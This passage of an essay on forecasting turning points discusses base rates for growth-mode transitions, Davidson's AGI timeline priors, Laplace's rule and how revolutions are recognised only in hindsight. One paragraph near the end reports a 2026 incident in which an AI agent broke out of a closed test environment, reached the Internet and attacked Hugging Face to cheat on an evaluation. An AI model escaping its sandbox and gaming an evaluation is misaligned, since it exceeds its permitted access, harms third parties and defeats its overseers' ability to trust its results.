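The higher figure is the chance of an event at least as large as the smallest one on the list, and eleven of the twelve events are cases of people in one region starting to farm. Lowering the threshold makes a qualifying event more likely, but that event may be smaller, so the higher figure does not mean that another Industrial Revolution is six times as likely.

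The starting date also matters, because a record that begins with farming is certain to contain at least one transition. If we treat farming as the start and count only later transitions, one remains, and the chance falls to 0.8 percent per century.

### Measuring time by growth

Both estimates assume that a century in the Stone Age offered as much opportunity for a transition as a century does now. That would make sense if transitions came from something like random changes in the climate. If they come from people trying new things, or from the economy reaching a new size, a modern century should offer much more opportunity.

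One way to allow for this is to measure time by doublings of world product, which rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at Roodman's subsistence level of $400 a year) to $74 trillion in 2019. That is a roughly 46,000-fold increase, or 15.5 doublings. If world product keeps doubling every 19 years, its pace from 2000 to 2019, the next century will contain 5.3 more doublings, about a third as many as the previous 12,000 years.

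The calculation is then the same for any clock:

expected transitions = past transitions × (length of next century / length of past record)

If the next century has 5.3 doublings, a rate of two transitions per 15.5 doublings gives 2 × 5.3 / 15.5, or about 0.68 expected transitions. If transitions occur at random, the chance of at least one in that century is 1 − e^(−0.68), or about 49 percent.

The table adds a third clock, the total number of years people have lived. This clock is based on the rough totals from the previous section and an assumed future population of nine billion.

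| Clock | Past record | Next century | Chance with two past transitions | Chance with twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12,000 | 100 | 1.7% | 10% |
| Doublings of world product | 15.5 | 5.3 | 49% | 98% |
| Years lived by people | 1.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 68% | over 99% |

Counting twelve past transitions instead of two multiplies the expected number in the next century by six. Measuring time in doublings instead of calendar years multiplies it by about 40, because the next century is 1/120 of the record in calendar years and about a third of it in doublings. The choice of time measure therefore affects the forecast more than whether farming is counted as beginning once or eleven times.

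Hanson's own figures show why he chose doublings:

| Growth mode | Length in years | Length in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 548 million | 16 |
| Hunting | 2 million | 9 |
| Farming | 6,400 | 7.5 |

The longest mode lasted about 85,000 times as long as the shortest in years, but only about twice as long in doublings. Counting in doublings is also why he could call the next transition "perhaps overdue" in 2008. The industrial economy was less than 300 years old, much younger than farming, but by his count it had already doubled about ten times.

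Three growth modes are too few to prove that doublings are the right unit for timing transitions, and using doublings also requires a forecast of growth. If growth slowed to one doubling every 50 years, the next century would contain only two, and the chance of a transition in that century would fall from 49 percent to 23 percent.

### The same choice in a forecast of AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, faced this choice when he estimated how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, which he defined as AI that matches people at virtually every mental task at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were and based his estimate on reference classes and the lack of success so far.

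One of Davidson's classes was technological developments that transformed work and society, and he assumed there had been two. Two events in 12,000 calendar years would give a chance of one in 6,000 per year. He instead assumed that the chance in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress, and got one in 130, or about 54 percent over a century. That is close to the 49 percent from doublings. He treated his estimate as an upper limit for AGI, because some other technology could cause the next transformation.

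Davidson also tested how the forecast changes with the way years are counted. The count of failed years could start in 5000 BC, on the view that humans have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, and the chance of AGI at the start was one in 100 per year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 0.22 percent. But when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 were equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance rose to between 4 and 5 percent.

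Even for the period since 1956, when AI research began, the forecast depends on how time is measured. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's central estimates for 2036: 4 percent if time is measured in calendar years, 8 percent if by growth in the total amount of research, and 15 percent if by growth in the computing power used to train AI. Part of the increase from 8 to 15 percent comes from a later starting date.

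All of these calculations assume that the chance of success is the same in each unit of time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson explained when this assumption fails. If the average wait is 200 years and the breakthrough arrives all at once, a one-in-200 chance each year is reasonable. If progress consists of many small steps and only half of them are done, success in the next five years is much less likely than that rate implies.

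The same argument works in the other direction when few steps remain, so the forecast depends on how close researchers are, which we can't learn by counting past revolutions. Hanson estimated how close they were partly from a new reference class, earlier booms of excitement about AI, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than those earlier booms would have suggested.

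### What a count of zero implies

Davidson thought there might be no past development with as much impact as AGI. A conservative count would then be zero, but the forecast need not be. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 120 centuries, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next century a chance of 1/122, or 0.8 percent. With two successes, the chance would be 2.5 percent. If 98 prophecies of a new world have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1 percent chance of coming true, so even taw's class does not justify certainty that it will fail.

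But Laplace's rule is very sensitive to what counts as a trial. If each doubling of world product is a trial, and there were no successes in the first 15.5 doublings, the rule gives about a 24 percent chance of a success in the next 5.3. Davidson found the same problem in forecasting AI. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years if a trial was one year, and 99 percent if it was one month. Both figures are absurdly high because the rule assumes that the first trial is as likely to succeed as to fail. Davidson replaced that assumption with a starting probability taken from several reference classes.

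### Combining several classes

His method was to list the classes that seemed relevant, work out what each implied, and weight them by how relevant they were. He used four:

| Reference class | Chance of AGI per year at the start of research | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | more than 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 or 1 in 50 | most |
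| Developments that transformed work and society | less than 1 in 130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | less than 1 in 100, or less than 1 in 300 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | least |

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best estimate of 1 in 300, and thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Past revolutions therefore somewhat influenced the result, but nobody had to decide whether they were the one correct comparison.

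The method of combining estimates also affects the forecast. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) studied how much damage superhuman AI might do, using classes such as the large animals that died out after humans arrived. He combined the estimates from these classes with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and then takes a root. A single zero would make the result zero, so he replaced any zero with the next most extreme estimate.

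Suppose we give equal weight to three forecasts of a transition in the next century: taw's zero, 1.7 percent from calendar years and 49 percent from doublings. The ordinary average is 17 percent. Freitas Groff's method replaces the zero with 1.7 percent and gives about 5 percent. Combining classes keeps the forecast from depending on only one of them, but the forecaster still chooses the classes, the weights and the formula.

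Some writers would leave out base rates. *You are moving out of your reference class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, accepts that base rates work in ordinary life, where most projects run late and most new companies stay small. It argues that AI may fall outside the range where such comparisons hold, and repeats Yudkowsky's warning about being "pathetically overconservative". This is a good objection to comparing AI with a typical new company, but a weaker one to comparing it with farming and industry, since neither was typical of what came before.

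## Naming a turning point before, during and after it

Forecasters who compare the next great change with the rise of farming or industry know how those earlier changes turned out, but the people living through them did not, and the changes were named only later. A count made afterwards may therefore include changes that nobody at the time would have counted and leave out others that seemed enormous when they happened.

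### Why some descriptions come late

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even a perfect record of events, made as they happened, would be incomplete as history. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything the moment it happens, including people's thoughts. In 1618 this chronicler could have described every detail of the revolt in Prague, when rebels threw imperial officials out of a window, but could not have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

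Danto called these narrative sentences. As van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative*, they refer to two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Danto's other example is a man planting a prize-winning rose. A neighbour watching him can't yet describe the planting that way, because the rose wins its prize later.

"The Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain" is also a narrative sentence, since it describes the first mills and engines in terms of the growth that followed. Someone in 1770 could have predicted that growth, but only from evidence such as new machines and the price of coal, while historians can use the growth itself as evidence. Danto compared historical evidence to footprints, which exist only after the event.

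*What did Danto show?*, a paper critical of Danto's wider conclusions, gives two reasons why a description may come late. First, the outcome may still be open. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can say whether a new species has begun until many generations have passed. Second, people may lack the necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scored rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the signs were as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

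The first people to sow wild wheat could not have recognized farming as a turning point, for two reasons. They had no concept of a domesticated plant, and they could not know that crops would one day feed most of the world. People can develop a missing concept at any time and then use it to make sense of old evidence. But while the outcome is still undecided, more research does not help, and people have to wait.

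### How long people have to wait

The sociologist Andrew Abbott defined a turning point as joining two stable courses, so we can identify it only in hindsight, once enough time has passed to show that a new course has begun. *Turning points* (2008), a blog post on social theory, reaches the same conclusion about history, saying that "we can't" know that we are at a turning point.

This is too strong, because the wait depends on how fast the new trend grows. Suppose ordinary ups and downs move output by as much as 10 percent, so a new trend becomes clear only when output is 10 percent above the old trend. The first two rows below use Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for England, and the others start from the recent growth of world product.

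| Change in growth | Time until output is 10 percent above the old trend |
|---|---|
| English productivity in 1600, from zero to 2 percent a decade | 48 years |
| English productivity in 1810, from 2 to 5 percent a decade | 33 years |
| World product, from doubling every 19 years to every 6 | 14 months |
| World product, from doubling every 19 years to every month | 4 days |

People in 1600 would have waited most of a lifetime to notice a change in economic growth. If the economy began growing as fast as Hanson expects it to in the next growth mode, anyone with up-to-date figures would notice within days or weeks.

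Noticing a new trend is easier than knowing that it will last. A labourer in 1450, when English wages were still high after the Black Death, might reasonably have thought that poverty was ending for good, but the gains were gone by 1630. In *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, Legewie and Tucci (2019) similarly object to Abbott's suggestion that turning points are the peaks and troughs of a curve, because a peak may be part of a repeating cycle.

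Abbott's definition is also hard to apply to growth that never settles. If each improvement in machines speeds up the next, there is no new stable course, and people could live through an intelligence explosion without ever being entitled to call it a turning point. Abbott did allow for other patterns. *A Life History and Mixed Methods approach to examining Turning Points* (O'Carroll and Gray, 2010) lists four types from his work, including a move from a stable course into a period of randomness. Vinge's limit on prediction fits that type, while Hanson's switch between growth modes is a move from one stable course to another.

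### Can people notice a transition from inside it?

Kevin Kelly thinks people cannot recognise a turning point while they are living through it. In a Technium post that also criticised Kurzweil's logarithmic charts, he argued that a transition to a new level of organisation is visible only from the new level. To a single neuron, the growth of a mind would look like a slow gathering of more neurons.

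Kelly's main example is language, which he illustrates with a friend's story about cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago. One suddenly realises that they are all talking. The others ask what he means by "talking" and suspect that he has been drinking. The story is funny because they need language to notice that they have it. Kelly concluded that life over the next hundred years would seem ordinary, while people slowly recognised that something new had been there for a while.

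Language is a favourable example for Kelly because it probably developed over many generations and nobody wrote anything down. Industrialisation is a better test, since people wrote about it as it happened.

Some of the best-informed observers missed the start of the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when James Watt's improved steam engine was just coming into use. Smith mentioned steam engines mainly in an anecdote about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that he could go and play. Smith expected growth to stop once a country had become as rich as its land and situation allowed.

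Others noticed while the change was still under way. In 1814 the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that he was astonished by how far British manufacturing had come in thirty years. In 1829 Thomas Carlyle called his time the Age of Machinery. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that an industrial revolution had transformed English society, and that people were only beginning to recognise its historical importance.

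Similarly, the names "industrial revolution" and "Neolithic revolution" appeared long after the changes they describe began. The earliest known use of "industrial revolution" is in a letter of 1799 by the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto, who thought that one had begun in France. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied the term to Britain in 1837, and Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures, published in 1884, made it standard in English. The earliest known use therefore came about 40 years after the usual starting date of 1760, and general use about 120 years after it. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe made "Neolithic revolution" familiar in the 1930s, some 12,000 years after people began to farm.

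Kelly's claim therefore holds for farming and probably for language, but not for industry. People in the early nineteenth century could see that something very large was happening, but not where it would lead. Engels, for one, expected a workers' revolution in England. Kelly expects the next transition to pass unnoticed too, but this depends on its being slow. In a 2026 exchange with readers of his newsletter, he agreed that a sudden change in how society is organised could come "any day now", with or without an intelligence explosion.

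### Three mistakes of hindsight

A person who looks back can choose the criteria to suit the result. Suppose a historian has six measures, such as wages, energy use and literacy, and each has a one-in-ten chance of jumping in any century for ordinary reasons. If the measures move independently, at least one will jump in about 47 percent of centuries (1 − 0.9^6), and a historian who looks at all six before choosing which one matters will call each of those centuries a turning point. Shalizi's six-item checklist carries this risk, since he wrote it knowing what industrialisation had done.

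The wording of a question can also fix the count. Glen Elder and his colleagues, who studied how military service shaped people's lives, asked each person to list five turning points. Anyone who completes such a form reports five, however eventful their life has been. Legewie and Tucci instead asked people to tell their life stories without mentioning turning points, because asking about them directly suggests the answer. Asking people to list the great milestones of history has the same effect.

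People also tend to remember only the changes that lasted. In 1810 the chemist Humphry Davy showed that chlorine is an element. This meant that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, although Antoine Lavoisier had taught that every acid does. A new professor at Harvard spent much of his 1817 inaugural lecture praising this "second revolution in chemistry". Few chemists or historians call it a revolution now, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, though chemists had to rethink what an acid was. Today's textbooks leave out the revolutions that people hailed and later dropped, so someone who studies only the textbook cases will conclude that contemporaries are good at recognising revolutions.

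A name can also join many slow changes into one event. The historian Herbert Butterfield popularised the phrase "the scientific revolution" in lectures in 1948, using it for the period from 1300 to 1800. Rupert Hall's 1954 book dated its start to 1500, and most scholars later placed it in the seventeenth century, so the name has covered anything from one century to five. The historian Steven Shapin opened his book on the subject with "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution".

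The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) explains Shapin's objection that the period saw many different changes in theory, instruments and institutions that no single description fits. Many historians now use "the Scientific Revolution" to name a topic rather than a clearly bounded event. Most historians still agree that science changed faster in this period than before.

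The count of revolutions, like the count of singularities, depends on the threshold, and Herbert Butterfield and Thomas Kuhn used very different ones. Butterfield recognized one scientific revolution, which he ranked above everything since the rise of Christianity. Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962, recognized hundreds, including the discovery of X-rays, and some of them directly involved only a hundred or so researchers. "Neolithic revolution" raises the same difficulty, because one name covers all the separate beginnings of farming.

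### Announcing a revolution too early

The opposite mistake is to declare a turning point before its outcome is clear. The sociologist Carrigan (2014) discusses his colleague Graham Crow's warning against "the premature identification of endings and new beginnings". Concepts that draw attention to change make it easy to overlook what has stayed the same.

Otto's letter of 1799 is an early example. He was right that an industrial revolution was under way, but most historians date French industrialisation to decades later. Since the 1940s, writers have repeatedly announced another industrial revolution.

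| Writer | Date | Number given | What was to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener, mathematician | 1948 | second | automatic control and computing |
| Harry Elmer Barnes, historian | 1948 | fourth | atomic energy |
| Walt Rostow, economist | 1980s | fourth | microelectronics, genetic engineering |
| Jeremy Rifkin, writer on economics | 2011 | third | the Internet and renewable energy |
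| Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum | 2016 | fourth | digital, physical and biological technologies combined |

In the same year, one writer called the next industrial revolution the second and another called it the fourth. They had no common rule for counting the earlier ones. People still described the fourth as arriving 68 years later.

Wiener was right that automatic machines would take over much factory and office work. But none of these announcements has so far been followed by a lasting threefold speedup in the growth of world product, the lowest threshold applied earlier to Hanson's growth modes. Several of them were correct if the threshold is instead based on how widely people use a technology.

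### Announcements that the singularity has begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return.

His main evidence was that existing AI tools were helping researchers build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. This criterion sets a low threshold. Anyone who accepts it should also count the use of computers to design better computers, which engineers had been doing for decades, and the use of machine tools to make better machine tools in the nineteenth century.

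Figures in Altman's essay also suggest a higher threshold. He reported that some scientists felt two or three times as productive as before AI, and wrote that progress would be very different if people could do a decade's research in a year (a 10-fold speedup) or in a month (120-fold). By his figures, research in June 2025 was at the lowest threshold used here and well short of either speedup.

Another passage makes it harder to say that a takeoff had started. Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. A takeoff on such a curve has no particular starting time unless someone chooses a level that counts as the beginning, and Altman did not choose one. He expected each new wonder to become routine soon after it arrived. People may well experience such a change that way, but they experienced railways and electric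 light the same way.

Readers immediately argued about the claim. Fortune (2025) took it to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and suggested that new research might support this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure people when the default outcome was clearly bad. His reply disputes the word "gentle" but does not address the date.

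In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk posted much the same thing in response to a post about recent advances in AI. A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the Internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group whether this showed that the singularity had arrived. Jackson said that a singularity would require people to lose control of the AI, and the AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agent had been pursuing a task that people gave it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

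| Statement | Implied criterion | Earlier technologies that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | tools help to build better tools | machine tools, computers |
| Musk, July 2026 | none stated | cannot be judged |
| Jackson's reply, July 2026 | machines escape control, set their own goals and sustain themselves | none |

Jackson and Altman could agree on every fact about the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about the singularity. Jackson's criterion is conservative and gives a count of zero so far. It depends on control, not on growth or prediction, so Jackson would not count an economy that doubled every month under full human control.

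Altman also said in July that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what would come after superintelligent AI. He apparently expects there to be something worth working on after the singularity.

### Safeguards and their limits

Fixing the threshold in advance, as AI Impacts did in its survey of inventions, is the simplest protection against choosing criteria to suit the result. For the world economy, one could decide now that the next singularity begins once world product has doubled in about six years instead of 19. Nobody could then announce it early or deny it afterwards. But this threshold would miss changes that don't affect output, which might include a takeover by machines or a government making its values permanent. Growth figures are also subject to revision, as when Crafts and Harley halved the estimate of British productivity growth for 1760 to 1800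 nearly two centuries later.

Using evidence from the time helps avoid reading later knowledge into the past, but contemporaries may notice a great change and misjudge what it is. Van den Akker gives the example of Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, who in 1814 saw "a great moral change coming in Europe" after talks among the allies fighting Napoleon. Historians now value those talks as a step towards the modern international order, which he did not have in mind. There is no written evidence from the beginnings of farming and language.

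Fitting a model only to early data and then checking its forecast is a stricter test. Hanson did this with data up to 1900, and Roodman with data up to 1700, but neither test fully removes hindsight. Nobody in 1700 or 1900 had these estimates of world product, which modern scholars compiled knowing that an industrial revolution had happened. Hanson also chose to look for a series of growth modes because he already knew about farming and industry. A forecast written down today and checked in twenty years would avoid both problems.

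The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen proposed a different safeguard in *Revolution in Science* (1985). He accepts an event as a revolution when four groups of witnesses all call it one: scientists of the time, later scientific writings in the same field, historians past and present, and scientists working in the field today. Lavoisier's chemistry passes easily, since Lavoisier himself announced a revolution and later chemists and historians have agreed. Davy's contemporaries called his discovery a revolution, but historians and chemists today do not.

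Cohen meant his tests for science, but they can be adapted to the Industrial Revolution.

| Witnesses | Verdict on the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|
| Writers of the time | divided: Blanqui and Engels called it a revolution, Smith saw nothing of the kind |
| Later economic writing | yes, especially after Toynbee's lectures |
| Historians past and present | mostly yes, though many now describe it as slow |
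| Economists today | yes |

It passes, but it could not have passed before about the 1880s, when a later generation had given its opinion. The tests therefore cannot settle a current claim. Altman and Musk can serve as contemporary witnesses, but they are building the technology, so they resemble Lavoisier judging his own work. The other three groups of witnesses do not exist yet, so nobody can tell from the tests whether AI in 2026 is more like Lavoisier's chemistry or Davy's.

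The review in The New York Review of Books also objects that Cohen counts words when he should look at events. In the 1790s doctors stopped blaming most illness on an imbalance of fluids and began to locate diseases in particular organs, and teaching hospitals spread. Hardly anyone called this a revolution, so it does not appear in Cohen's book. The reviewer would decide whether Quebec really had a "quiet revolution" by looking at facts such as its birth rate, which fell in one generation from nearly the highest in the world to nearly the lowest.

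Cohen did look at events in some cases. Copernicus published too early for the modern sense of "revolution", so Cohen asked whether astronomy had changed. He found that it had changed little until Kepler and Galileo took up Copernicus's idea around 1610, so he did not count Copernicus's work as a revolution. That is the better test, but it still needs a threshold for how much change is enough. Witnesses can also agree on a misleading name, since four groups who all learned the phrase "the Scientific Revolution" from the same textbooks will all say that there was one.

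### Does late recognition make a turning point less real?

*What did Danto show?* gives good reasons to think that historians did not invent the great turning points, even if people named them only afterwards. The marks of the glaciers were in the Welsh valley while Darwin was looking for fossils, and old astronomical photographs contained images of black holes before anyone had the concept. Similarly, farming spread and English productivity rose whether or not anyone had a word for these changes. *Danto's Dialectic* adds that, for Danto, a later standpoint makes historical knowledge possible, whereas sceptics treat it as a barrier.

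This reply works best where people lacked only the concept, and less well where the outcome was still open. On Danto's view of time, the statement that a thirty-year war was beginning was neither true nor false in 1618, because the rest of the war had not happened. Similarly, biologists do not doubt that species are real, but they cannot say at the moment a population divides that it has produced a new one.

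Danto admitted "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in how historians group events into stories. Van den Akker answers that other historians limit this arbitrariness, because a new account has to be consistent with the rest of what they know. For singularities, this requirement constrains claims about dates and growth rates much more than claims about how many there were. Historians can show that a proposed break in English growth did not happen, but they can treat the breaks of 1600 and 1810 as one event or two without contradicting any evidence.

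The claim that the singularity has begun is uncertain for two reasons. Future historians may use concepts that nobody has yet to describe what AI systems can already do. And whether 2025 started a lasting change in growth, or in who controls the world, depends partly on events that have not happened.
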